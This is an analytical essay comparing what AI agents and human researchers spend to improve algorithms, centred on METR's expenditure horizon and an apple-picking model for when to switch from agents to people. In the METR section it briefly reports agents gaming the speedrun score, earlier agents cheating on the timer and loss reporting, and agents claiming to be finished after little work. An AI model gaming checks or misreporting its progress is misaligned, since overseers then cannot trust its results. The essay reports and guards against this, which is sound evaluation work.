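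The Amazon report is unusual in stating how much human work went into the starting point. Engineers had spent four weeks building the system that the agents then improved in the more expensive search. That system placed a customer's next purchase among six recommendations 3.8% of the time, and the agents raised this to about 6.9% over more than 60 experiments. At $150 an hour, the engineers' four weeks would cost $24,000, but that covers only the work of reaching 3.8%. To compare the engineers' cost with the agents', Amazon would have needed engineers to continue from 3.8% too, as researchers have done in the few trials with a human baseline.

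### A search can pay for itself without being cheaper than people

AlphaEvolve shows why these are separate questions. Besides the 23% speedup of a routine used to train Gemini, Cunningham and Shetty cite a better rule for scheduling jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide. For every $1 billion Google spends on computing each year, the recovered capacity is worth $7 million. At $7 million a year, a search that cost $1 million would pay for itself within two months.

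The value of the saving can't show whether Google should have used automated search or engineers, because it is the same whether or not engineers could have found the rule for less. If a team of engineers could have found it for $300,000, a million-dollar search would have wasted $700,000 despite its large return. But if engineers had already tried for years without success, the search might have been worth almost any price.

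Google DeepMind's statement that days of automated experiments replaced weeks of expert effort doesn't show whether the search cost less either, because that depends on how many chips it used. For example, if an expert needed four 40-hour weeks at $150 an hour, the work would cost $24,000. A three-day search at $2 per chip-hour would cost $144,000 on 1,000 chips, six times as much as the expert, but only $1,440 on ten chips.

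A search can also cost more than it saves. Karpathy's search was probably cheaper than paying someone to find the same 11% saving, but his program could already match GPT-2 for $73. Saving 11% on that run is worth about $8, so he would have to repeat it 15 times to recover even the $120 spent on chip time.

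## Humans and AI agents compared at equal budgets

To find out whether an AI agent is cheaper than a person, experimenters have to give both the same problem and see what each achieves for the same money. Most trials instead give both the same amount of time, or compare the agent's score with one that people reached earlier at an unknown cost.

RE-Bench, a 2024 set of machine-learning engineering tasks, gave AI agents and human experts equal time. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. On PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published research, agents were also ahead at first and people later.

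An hour of an agent's work and an hour of an expert's cost different amounts, so a comparison at equal time is not a comparison at equal cost. RE-Bench also reports scores against spending, but METR points out that this spending excludes the compute used to run experiments, which can be most of an agent's cost.

### The expenditure horizon

METR turned the crossing point into a measure of an agent's ability. If s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending *x* dollars and s_H(x) is the human score for the same money, METR defines the expenditure horizon as

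sup { x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x) },

which is, in effect, the largest budget at which the agent still matches or beats people.

Suppose human researchers cost $2,500 for each 1% improvement, the rate METR estimated for the NanoGPT speedrun, and an agent finds 1% for $500 and then nothing more. The agent's horizon, the budget at which people match it, is $2,500. An agent that needs $2,000 to find the same 1% and then stalls has the same horizon. Once an agent stalls, its horizon depends on how much improvement it has found and hardly at all on what that improvement cost. At the horizon, the agent saves nothing, because people would have achieved the same gain for the same money.

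Developers often report only whether an agent beat a person's score after 8 or 40 hours. Two agents that both beat that score look equally good, even if one improved the program far more. The horizon uses the whole curve, so METR needs fewer runs to distinguish two models.

The measure stops working if agents beat people at every budget, because the curves never cross. It also becomes unstable when the two curves have similar slopes. Suppose an agent finds its first 1% for $1,000 and each further 1% for $3,000, while each 1% from human researchers still costs $2,500. The horizon is then $10,000. If each further 1% costs the agent $2,600 instead, or 13% less, the horizon quadruples to $40,000.

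### METR's runs on the speedrun

In July 2026, METR reported on six models that had each tried to improve the speedrun on its own. They started from record 78, set in March 2026, which trains the small language model in 85.56 seconds. Each run could last up to five days and cost up to $10,000, including model usage and chip time. The agents had 32 H100 chips, four times as many as one speedrun attempt uses, so they could test several ideas at once. METR's software prompted them to keep going, because agents often report that they are finished after doing little work.

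Experiments accounted for about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. At $2 per chip-hour, running 32 chips for five days costs about $7,700, so continuous access uses up most of the budget whether or not the experiments are worth running. METR thinks its set-up was inefficient and that a better one would find the same improvements for less money.

Training times and losses vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that look faster even if they aren't. METR therefore re-ran every claimed improvement at least 40 times, along with the best three versions for each $500 spent. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had appeared to improve the program, but the repeat runs showed no gain. Four models made real progress, with horizons from $600 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, which gave it a horizon of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster, which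 gave it a horizon of $3,300.

METR also calculated the two leading models' horizons for a lower and a higher human cost. The agent and the human achieve the same improvement at the horizon, so dividing the horizon by the human cost per 1% improvement gives the size of that improvement.

| Human cost per 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain by then | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
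| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

GPT-5.5 found almost all of its improvements in its first $2,300 of spending, and the next $7,000 added practically nothing. Opus 4.8 added about 0.1% after its first $3,300. (Its horizon of $14,400 is above the spending limit, so METR presumably assumed that the agent would have found nothing more after the run ended.) At METR's estimated rate, people with $10,000 would have cut training time by about 4%.

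METR expects a more efficient set-up to change the horizons very little because, even if Opus 4.8 had found its 1.44% for free, people could have matched it for $3,600. A cheaper search would save more money at small budgets, but the agent would have to find more improvements to raise the horizon much further.

The human cost affects the horizons far more. If people could find a 1% improvement for $1,000, they would overtake both agents almost immediately. At $4,700, the estimate that includes one contestant's background thinking, the horizons would be about $6,500 for Opus 4.8 and $4,400 for GPT-5.5. METR counts experiment compute for the agents but not for the contestants. Adding the contestants' $150 to $200 of compute per 1% improvement would raise the horizons by about 7%.

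METR ran each model only once, so the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 may be partly luck. The gap between the best agents and the human effort is much harder to explain by luck, because both horizons are below 2% of the $250,000 that METR estimates the speedrun's human labour was worth.

### Which improvements were worth keeping

A human contestant's record counts only if the speedrun's maintainer accepts the change. METR asked the maintainer to apply the same standard to the agents' main changes.

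| Model | Change | Estimated saving | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Give the last training stage a larger share of a shorter schedule | 0.6–0.8% | Acceptable, good |
| Opus 4.8 | Let the model look back over less text in the third stage | 0.6% | Acceptable, less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Train past the planned end until the loss reaches the target | 0.55% | Rejected, brittle |
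| Opus 4.8 | Widen the training window in the extra steps at the end | 0.1% | Acceptable, less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Fix occasional memory failures | about 0 | Rejected, no impact |
| GPT-5.5 | Use a running average of the output layer's weights for the final check | 0.5% | Acceptable, good |
| GPT-5.5 | Stop updating some large layers when the loss is almost at the target | 0.5% | Rejected, brittle |
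| GPT-5.5 | Load the training text faster | 0.4% | Acceptable, good |
| GPT-5.5 | Stop updating some small parameters for the last 40 or so steps | 0.1–0.2% | Acceptable, less general |
| GPT-5.5 | Add more steps at the final learning rate | 0.1% | Acceptable, less general |

The maintainer would have accepted seven of the ten. The savings come from the agents' intermediate scores and add up to more than the totals METR confirmed. METR estimates that roughly 60% of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and 50% of the speedup from GPT-5.5 is acceptable. Counting only those shares lowers the horizons to at most about $2,200 and $1,200, respectively.

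GPT-5.5 timed individual steps in its training logs to find the faster way of loading text, which the maintainer called the "coolest one". Most of the agents' other work was much less inventive. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions, largely by varying the same few settings. The maintainer described such changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models.

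METR regards two of the rejected changes as attempts to game the score. One stops training at the first check where the loss reaches the target. The other skips part of the program's work once the loss is within about 0.001 of the target. The maintainer considered some of the underlying techniques reasonable, but the agents had fitted them so closely to this target that a small change elsewhere could break them.

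Agents had cheated more directly in earlier versions of the test. METR responded by moving the timer into a file the agents could not edit and checking that the model was untrained when the timer started. Instead of reporting its own loss, the agents' code now has to return the model's raw predictions, and a protected program calculates the loss from them. A fair trial needs these precautions, but METR's figure of $10,000 per run does not include their cost.

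### Runs from an older record

METR had first tried starting from record 12, set in November 2024, when training took about 5 minutes. It left these runs out of its estimates because the models seemed to draw on later records. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and named a technique from record 14. GPT-5.5 never wrote that it was working from memory, but it used ideas very similar to those in records 18, 22 and 24. METR could not establish whether GPT-5.5 had recalled these ideas or arrived at them independently.

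When METR asked the models directly, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 could name several records after number 12. None of the models in the main trial showed any knowledge of records after number 78. This matters most for Opus 4.8, because its training data extends to May 2026, two months after the starting point.

A recent starting point also has a drawback, because by record 78 the program already contained improvements that other AI systems had found, including record 72. This may have left agents fewer of the improvements they are good at finding, which would shorten their horizons. The comparison could also favor agents, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models on the speedrun. Such training would improve an agent's performance on the speedrun more than on other research.

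### Newer models

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) notes that METR's trial did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. It also cites Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 performs about as well as its predecessor with 26% fewer compute steps. That saving alone would barely change the horizon on the speedrun. For a larger change, Opus 5 would have to find improvements that Opus 4.8 missed.

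Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) tested all three, but without a matched human budget. The company, which builds tools for training AI models, ran 18 models on a different track of the speedrun. Contestants on this track may change only the optimiser and related settings, and compete to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. Each agent had eight H200 chips and no internet access. The agents started at 3,290 steps, and the best human entry needed 2,600.

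The table gives the best run for six of the models. The last column assumes a price of $2 per chip-hour throughout the run, which is low for H200s, and excludes the cost of model usage.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap to 2,600 closed | Days | Chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 | $3,300 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 | $1,100 |
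| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 | $1,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 | $1,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 | $2,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 | $400 |

Fable 5 made more progress in one day than Opus 4.8 made in three. Its expenditure horizon is therefore probably longer too, but nobody can calculate one from these runs because Prime Intellect did not estimate the cost of the human entries.

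Here too, the first gains were the cheapest. Fable 5 removed 280 steps on the first day, for about $400 in chip time, and another 284 over the following week or so, for about $3,000. These costs also cover only the runs that Prime Intellect chose to continue. It usually started at least three runs per model, compared them after about a day and continued the most promising one. Including two abandoned one-day runs would add nearly $800. Two runs of the same model ended about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, so Opus 4.8's 24-step lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is only weak evidence that it is better at this task.

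Opus 4.8 reduced the number of steps by 8.3% in this trial, but it reduced training time by only about 1.5% in METR's, where it could spend several times as much. The two trials measured different things, but their starting points probably explain much of the difference. Prime Intellect's agents began with a tuned standard method and could catch up with published work, while METR's began where dozens of contestants had already stopped finding easy gains. According to Prime Intellect, none of its runs produced a fundamentally new method. The successful ingredients all resembled ones in the literature, so closing 82% of the gap to a human record doesn't mean doing 82% of the research behind it.

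Most of the models proposed similar ideas but tested them differently. Weaker models dropped promising ideas after a single unlucky run, or rejected ideas when the failure came from a bug in their own code. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results and retried failed ideas after the program had changed. Some compared two versions using the same random seed, which removes much of the noise and reveals smaller differences for the same money. Since experiments made up most of the cost in METR's trial, better testing could make agents considerably cheaper even if their ideas stayed the same.

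An earlier trial on the same track shows how much agents can depend on new human work. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 used about 14,000 H200-hours over two weeks, or $28,000 at $2 an hour. Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record at the time of 2,990. But people intervened about 100 times, mostly to see what the agents were doing, and the agents could read the contestants' latest entries, which supplied much of the final program. When Prime Intellect required the agents to use only ideas that passed a novelty check, they could not improve on the baseline.

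NanoGPT-Bench, from the AI company Intology, also cut the agents off from the internet. They had about 2.7 days on eight H100 chips to repeat what people had achieved on the speedrun in five months. By Prime Intellect's account, they recovered less than 10% of the human progress. The chip time would cost about $1,000, but this was not an equal-budget comparison, because it set a fixed amount of computing against five months of human effort. If human progress was steady, 10% of it took about 15 days, so an agent that came close to 10% in 2.7 days was faster than the human contestants over that stretch, though it may have been unable to go much further.

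### Anthropic's comparisons with people

Anthropic has published larger gains on an easier problem. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports an average speedup of about 3-fold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52-fold for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speedup.

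At $150 an hour, the researcher's work would cost $600 to $1,200. Anthropic does not say what the agent's runs cost or how far a person would get with more time, so the human curve has only one point and we can't find where it crosses the agent's. Anthropic also warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. In METR's trial, the code was already more than 30 times faster than the original when the agents received it.

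Anthropic reports more of the costs of a project on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the stronger model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute.

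If the researchers each worked 40 hours, their time would cost $12,000 at $150 an hour. The agents' $18,000 budget was therefore at most 50% larger, and the difference would be smaller if the researchers also spent money on experiments. The agents still spent less for each percentage point of the gap they closed, about $190 compared with $520 or more for the researchers. To reach 97% with $18,000, the researchers would have had to make progress much faster. However, the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the score overstates what the money bought. The $18,000 also excludes the work of the people who chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

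A trial from August 2026 had many more human participants. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents based on Opus 4.8 to train small language models out of unwanted behaviour, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods and had up to eight hours for each. On each of the seven problems with a human proposal, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours of searching on average.

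Chen and colleagues spent more money on the human researchers than on the agents. They paid the researchers $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours. Each problem attracted about four proposals, which comes to roughly $5,000 of human work if each took the full eight hours. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. At the paper's estimate of about $4 an hour per agent, model usage came to as much as $960, and the use of five chips perhaps added another $480.

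The comparison also favoured the agents, in a way that probably mattered more, because the researchers had to write down one idea and could not change it after seeing a result, while the agents tested about 150 methods per problem and kept the best. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates the winner's quality, although the leading methods improved on the untrained models in a separate test the agents had never seen. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues say they don't regard the result as a direct comparison. A fair comparison would give the researchers the same chips and let them spend their eight hours on repeated experiments.

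Chen and colleagues also compared 30 searches that started from the researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas did not improve the results. This suggests that paying an expert for a first idea adds little on problems with clear benchmarks and a large literature, which the agents read before they start. The comparison doesn't show what an expert could add by working alongside the agents throughout a search.

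### Whether agents are becoming more expensive

An agent's horizon could grow simply because its developer lets it use more computing for each task. To find out whether this was happening, Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), used METR's tests of software tasks to calculate what an agent costs for each hour the task would take a person. If an agent costs $26 to run on a task that takes an engineer two hours, its hourly cost is $13, however long the agent takes.

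Each model has a task length at which it costs the least per hour, and longer tasks cost more per hour. Ord read these lowest costs off a chart that METR had published with its tests of GPT-5. They ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Costs were far higher near the limit of what a model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks.

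The agents also failed about half the time at those limits. Even if the buyer can recognise a failure and try again, a 50% success rate doubles GPT-5's expected cost for each hour of human work completed from $120 to $240, which is twice the engineer's rate.

Ord found that models that could do longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour, and he inferred that the cost of the best available performance was rising exponentially. He called the evidence moderate. He looked at only a few models and did not plot cost against release date, and he suspected the prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high. All of these models are now at least a year old.

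Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, puts the cost much lower, at about 3% of the human cost per completed task. At Ord's human rate of $120 an hour, that is $3.60 an hour, which is within his range for the models' cheapest points. Both figures can be right if most completed tasks are well within an agent's abilities and Ord's highest costs apply to tasks it can barely do. The price of a fixed level of performance has also been falling quickly, even as the best performance has become more expensive. A laboratory's costs could therefore fall if it gives agents only routine tasks, but rise if it always gives them the hardest tasks they can do.

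Neither figure carries over directly to the search for better algorithms, which has no defined end point. In METR's trial, model usage made up only about 10% to 30% of the cost of most runs. For this kind of work, the price of an agent's time matters less than how many experiments it needs and how soon it stops finding improvements.

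## What a fair comparison counts, and when to switch from agents to humans

METR spent about $10,000 on Claude Opus 4.8's attempt at the NanoGPT speedrun and got a program that trains about 1.5% faster. That comes to about $6,700 per 1%, compared with METR's estimate of $2,500 for human contestants. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of the gain, or 0.9%, and counting only that part raises the agent's cost to about $11,000 per 1%.

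The human figure omits experiment compute, which the agent figure includes. Adding the contestants' compute raises their cost to only about $2,700, so the omission explains little of the gap.

Averaging over the whole run explains much more. The first $120 bought a gain of 0.12%, which would have cost $300 with human researchers. By $3,300, the gain had reached 1.32% and the agent's average cost had risen to the human level. The remaining $6,700 added less than 0.2%, at more than $30,000 per 1%. METR could have had almost the same program for a third of the money, so the high average is a reason to stop such a run early, but it isn't evidence against starting one.

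### Counting the same costs on both sides

The table shows what METR's two figures include.

| Item | Human figure ($2,500 per 1%) | Agent figure ($10,000 run) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed ideas on the way to a gain | Included | Included |
| Attempts that found nothing at all | Left out | Left out |
| Experiment compute | Left out | Included |
| Set-up and supervision | Mostly left out | Staff time left out |
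| Checking | Contestant's own checks included | METR's repeat runs probably left out |
| Upstream research | Left out | Left out |
| Education, or training the AI model | Partly included in the wage | Partly included in the API price |
| Gains the maintainer rejects | Left out | Included unless discounted |

Unproductive experiments can add a lot to the cost of an agent's search. Chandran and colleagues at Amazon considered about 65% of the roughly 150 experiments in their cheaper search productive, so each productive experiment cost about 1.5 times as much as the average experiment. The rest were technical failures, tiny adjustments and repeats. At least six times, the agent tried training for 100 passes through the data, although its instructions listed this as a failed approach.

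Chandran and colleagues estimate that the agents saved about eight engineer-weeks, worth $48,000 at $150 an hour. But their estimate assumes that engineers would have had to run all 220 experiments by hand, including the agents' failed and repeated ones. Engineers might have reached the same scores with far fewer. The agents' experiments also cost hundreds of dollars each in the more expensive search, and at $500 each, 60 of them would cost $30,000.

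Supervising an agent can cost more than the chips it runs on. Safdar and Saadeldin spent one to two hours a day watching for failures during the active phases of their ten-week search. If every working day was active, supervision took 50 to 100 hours, worth $7,500 to $15,000, while the chips cost about $4,800. They don't claim that the agent was cheaper than a researcher. Human researchers also need managing, so a fair comparison would include their managers' time.

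Checking may be the largest cost when experiments are cheap. In *rTaste* (2026), a test of how well AI agents choose research questions, proposing, implementing and rerunning five small experiments cost $15.31 on average. That is about $3 per experiment, or almost $8 for each one that was sound, valuable and new. Auditors judged 18% of the experiments implemented by Claude Opus 5.5 unsound, compared with 3% for GPT-6.1 Sol. If a person needed half an hour to audit each experiment, at $150 an hour, auditing five would cost $375, more than 20 times what the agent's work cost.

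AI agents can do some of the checking themselves. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates software projects to find the cheapest teams of developers and agents. On average, those teams spend 61% of their agent budget on security audits, code review and tests, and 28% on writing features.

Checking an algorithm also takes compute. Forty repeat runs of the speedrun cost about $15 in chip time, because each lasts less than 90 seconds. If each run took a day on the same eight chips, forty runs would cost about $15,000 for every version tested.

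Whether to count upstream research depends on the question. A laboratory deciding how to spend its next dollar can leave it out, because published papers are available to people and agents alike. An economist asking what progress has cost society should include it for both human and agent research. No accounting rule can correct for contamination, which occurs when the agent has already seen the answer in its training data.

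Similarly, the developer of a general-purpose AI model has already paid to train it, and a buyer covers part of that cost through the API price, just as an employer covers part of a researcher's education through the salary. But if a laboratory trains a model specially for algorithm search, it should divide the training cost among the searches. A model that costs $1 million to train and is used for 100 searches adds $10,000 to each, which would double the cost of a run like METR's.

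The last adjustment is for gains that don't hold up. The best score in Amazon's more expensive search, 6.9%, came from the most favourable of 11 test dates. The average across all 11 was 6.2%, which makes the improvement over the engineers' 3.8% about a quarter smaller. Chandran and colleagues had tested both systems only on past data, and pilots with real customers were still under way.

Some gains on small models also disappear on larger ones, whether humans or agents find them. If half of the contestants' gains carried over, their cost would rise to $5,000 per usable 1%. If a quarter of the agent's accepted gains carried over, its cost would rise to $44,000 per usable 1%. If the same share carried over for both, their costs would rise by the same factor and the comparison wouldn't change. The maintainer expected the agents' changes to be less useful for other models, but nobody has measured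 how much of either group's gains carries over.

### Why past averages mislead

METR estimates that all the human work on the speedrun cost $250,000. The 33-fold speedup equals roughly 350 successive 1% cuts, so people spent an average of about $720 per 1%. Opus 4.8 cost nine times that average, but less than three times the recent human cost of $2,500 per 1%. The average is lower because it includes early records that cost about $190 per 1%, and those gains are no longer available.

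The bias can also favour agents. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 works out at about $46 million for each 1% gain in training efficiency, while Andrej Karpathy's agent found gains in a small training program for about $11 of chip time per 1%. The first figure covers all of a frontier laboratory's research compute, while the second covers only chip time on a program that few people had tuned. The ratio of about four million is therefore almost useless for comparing the costs of agents and people.

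Even within one field, if each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much effort as the last, the eleventh takes ten times as much effort as the average of the first ten. People's tools have also changed, so a researcher who uses AI today may find a gain for less than it would have cost in 2024. A laboratory choosing between agents and people therefore needs to compare what the next gain would cost with each, starting from the same program at the same time.

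### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty compare improvements to apples on a tree to explain why agents often start well and then stall. A robot picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while a person picks slowly but can reach them all. The low apples are the improvements an agent can find, and they aren't necessarily small. On AlgoTune, a benchmark for speeding up numerical programs, one agent made a program 142 times faster just by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to an optimised library.

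Let *L* be the share of improvements an agent can reach. People find improvements at rate *h* per dollar and the agent finds those within its reach at rate *a*. After spending *x* on people and *y* on the agent,

share remaining = L × e^(−hx − ay) + (1 − L) × e^(−hx).

The first term covers the improvements that both can find, and the second covers those only people can find.

The next dollar spent on people finds a fraction *h* of everything that remains. The next dollar spent on the agent finds a fraction *a* of what remains within its reach. It is time to switch when the two amounts are equal. The factor e^(−hx) appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

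a × L × e^(−ay) = h × (L × e^(−ay) + 1 − L).

Solving for *y* gives the switching budget:

y = (1/a) × ln[L(a − h) / ((1 − L)h)].

Human spending drops out of the formula because people pick evenly from the whole tree, so their work doesn't change the agent's share of the remaining improvements. The formula applies only if *aL* is greater than *h*; otherwise, people are the better choice from the first dollar.

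Suppose an agent can reach 30% of the improvements and finds those ten times as fast per dollar as people do. The human rate is 1 per $100,000, so $1,000 of human work finds about 1% of what remains. The switching budget is then

$10,000 × ln(0.3 × 9 / 0.7) ≈ $13,500.

By that point, the agent has found 22% of all the improvements, or about three-quarters of those it can find. People would have charged about $25,100 to find as many, which is about $11,600 more than the agent cost.

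These shares aren't percentage gains in speed. To link the model to the research equation, Cunningham and Shetty treat efficiency as proportional to

[ln(1 / share remaining)]^(1/β),

where β measures how fast progress becomes harder. When only people work, the logarithm equals *hx*, so efficiency grows as a power of cumulative effort, as it does in the research equation. The agent's work has the same effect as adding $25,100 to past human spending. Its total contribution can never exceed $35,700 of human work, however long it runs, because 70% of the improvements stay out of reach.

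### Why the horizon overstates the agent's value

In the same example, the expenditure horizon is about $34,300. At that budget, the agent and people have each found 29% of the improvements, so using only the agent saves nothing over using only people. A laboratory that switches from the agent to people at the right point does better than one that uses only one of them.

| How the laboratory spends $34,300 | Share of improvements found |
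|---|---|
| All on the agent | 29% |
| All on people | 29% |
| $13,500 on the agent, then $20,800 on people | 37% |

The next table shows how the results depend on the agent's reach and speed. The human rate stays at 1 per $100,000.

| Agent's reach | Speed per dollar, relative to people | Switching budget | Cost saving | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10 | $4,600 | $1,100 | $9,900 |
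| 30% | 10 | $13,500 | $11,600 | $34,300 |
| 30% | 100 | $3,700 | $30,900 | $35,700 |
| 50% | 10 | $22,000 | $36,800 | $69,200 |

Making an agent ten times cheaper barely changes its horizon but nearly triples its saving. Only a very cheap agent has a horizon close to its cost saving. The saving is also more sensitive to reach than the horizon is. Doubling the reach from 15% to 30% multiplies the saving by more than ten and the horizon by about three and a half.

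A laboratory can't know in advance how much improvement an agent will find, but it can track the cost of recent gains. If human researchers cost $2,500 per 1% gain, the next $1,000 spent on the agent should produce at least 0.4% in confirmed gains to match them. If reviewers accept only 60% of the gains the agent reports, it needs to report about 0.7%. Gains come unevenly, so one poor stretch isn't enough reason to switch to humans.

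Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that agents in March 2026 could contribute about a week of professional work to a well-optimised program in one place, and about a month in another. METR's longest horizon in July, $3,300, equals only 22 hours at $150 an hour, though the speedrun's program already contained improvements found by AI systems.

### Why a second run adds little

After the agent in the example has spent $13,500, only 10% of the remaining improvements are within its reach. It still searches that 10% ten times as fast as people do, so the next dollar spent on it yields the same as a dollar spent on people, and every later dollar yields less. Another $13,500 spent on the same agent would find 6% of the original improvements, compared with 22% in the first run, while people would find 10% for the same money. Measured from this starting point, the agent's expenditure horizon is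 zero.

A second run from the original program wouldn't help much either, because it would mostly find the same improvements. It might find a few that the first run missed by chance, but the laboratory would still have to test whether the two sets of changes work together. Cunningham and Shetty conclude that although one agent may match one person's week of work, two agents won't match two people's.

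### Where the assumptions may fail

A better model can let the agent find more of the improvements. Suppose a new agent can find 50% of the original improvements at the same speed, and a laboratory starts it where the first one stopped. It would be worth spending another $16,100 on the new agent, for a further saving of $17,600. The mathematician Terence Tao describes a similar pattern for a well-known collection of problems posed by Paul Erdős. AI systems have helped solve about fifty of them, and about six hundred remain unsolved. He expects a few more to be solved when the models next improve.

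If an agent could find every improvement, the switching budget would be unlimited and the laboratory would never need to return to people. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "R&D automatability" for the point where AI systems can match human researchers' improvements at equal cost. They note that laboratories might still employ people after that because of regulation or slow adoption.

Better algorithms for training AI could raise the next agent's reach. Cunningham and Shetty extend their model to include this feedback. Suppose each percentage point of improvements adds 0.8 points to the next generation's reach, and improvements are spread evenly across levels of difficulty. A gain of 10 points then leads to gains of 8 and 6.4, so progress fades without human help. If each point instead adds 1.2 points, the gains grow. The outcome depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the current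 agent's reach, which nobody knows.

Human discoveries can also create new improvements for agents to find. A new optimiser, for instance, has settings that nobody has tuned. If, at the switching point in the example, such a discovery added easy improvements equal to 5% of the original total, it would be worth spending another $5,000 on the agent. The laboratory would then alternate between people and agents. Cunningham and Shetty leave out this effect and people's ability to concentrate on the problems agents can't solve. Both would make a mixed approach more valuable than the formula suggests.

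But an agent may also make later human work harder, by tuning a program so closely to its current design that any human change makes it worse at first. The Yale students in the speedrun had this difficulty with parts that earlier contestants had tuned. If agents cause more of this, human work will become more expensive after the switch, and the true saving will be smaller than $11,600.

The idea of a fixed reach is also hard to test, because the model defines reach by what an agent finds. An agent that stalls may lack ability or just have poor tools for running experiments. The evidence on ability is mixed. On several benchmarks, agents reportedly achieved superficial speedups without finding new algorithms. But TTT-Discover, an automated search from January 2026, beat the best human versions of a routine used in the protein-folding program AlphaFold by more than 15%. Experts said its strategy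 resembled the best human ones but was better executed.

Reach also varies with the problem. Cunningham and Shetty expect it to be greater where tests are cheap, as in improving prompts. A budget for switching from agents to humans that was measured on the speedrun may therefore be wrong for other research.

### Human–agent teams

The basic model lets people and agents take turns but not work together, though in practice many researchers already use AI in their work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. They also cite a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues which found that AI made engineers less productive, so self-reports may be too optimistic.

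If AI made people in the worked example 1.5 times as productive, after accounting for the cost of using it, the switching budget would fall from $13,500 to $8,900, and the saving from running the agent alone would fall from $11,600 to $4,100. AI as a whole would be more valuable, but both figures would fall because the autonomous agent would be compared with people who also use AI.

Amazon's experience suggests that people can contribute most by changing the direction of a search. In the cheaper search, the score measured how similar the books in each group were. Agents started from two to three days of manual work and raised the score from 0.348 to 0.691. Engineers then changed the instructions three times. One change lowered the best score to 0.633, and the last raised it to 0.735. Chandran and colleagues conclude that agents optimise well within an approach but need outside direction to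 find a new one.

An AI agent can also provide the outside direction. In its more expensive search, Amazon added a separate agent that suggested a new approach whenever progress stalled, and the best score then rose from 5.5% to 6.9%. Amazon had no control group, so part of that gain may have come from running more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions in AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. People's advantage in choosing a direction may therefore be shrinking.

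In the simulations in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, teams with capable agents were cheaper than human-only teams in almost every scenario. Developers still cost more than agents in 65% of the cheapest teams, and the median team spent 32 cents on agents for each dollar on developers. Software projects have a defined end point, so these proportions may not apply to research.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that institutions will increasingly pay researchers to understand results, check them and decide what to study next, but warns that those deciding on cost alone won't pay for this work. A cost per 1% would leave out much of the work's value, because a person who understands why a change works may be able to use the same idea elsewhere.

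To find the best mix, a laboratory would need to compare agents, people and teams at several budgets, all starting from the same program. Cunningham and colleagues list this comparison among the data they most want from AI companies.

### One-time jumps or lasting acceleration

Most other models of AI-assisted research describe the state of an algorithm with a single number, its efficiency. In some of them, AI multiplies the productivity of human researchers by automating part of their work. In others, AI systems replace researchers, and only the cost of compute limits how many can work at once. In both groups, more capable AI permanently raises the rate of progress. But in the apple-picking model, each new agent causes a one-time jump, after which progress continues at the human rate.

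Total progress over time is a poor way to tell these models apart. Developers release new AI systems so often that a series of jumps can look like a smooth acceleration. Progress can also be rapid without amplifying itself, and self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible, as *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows.

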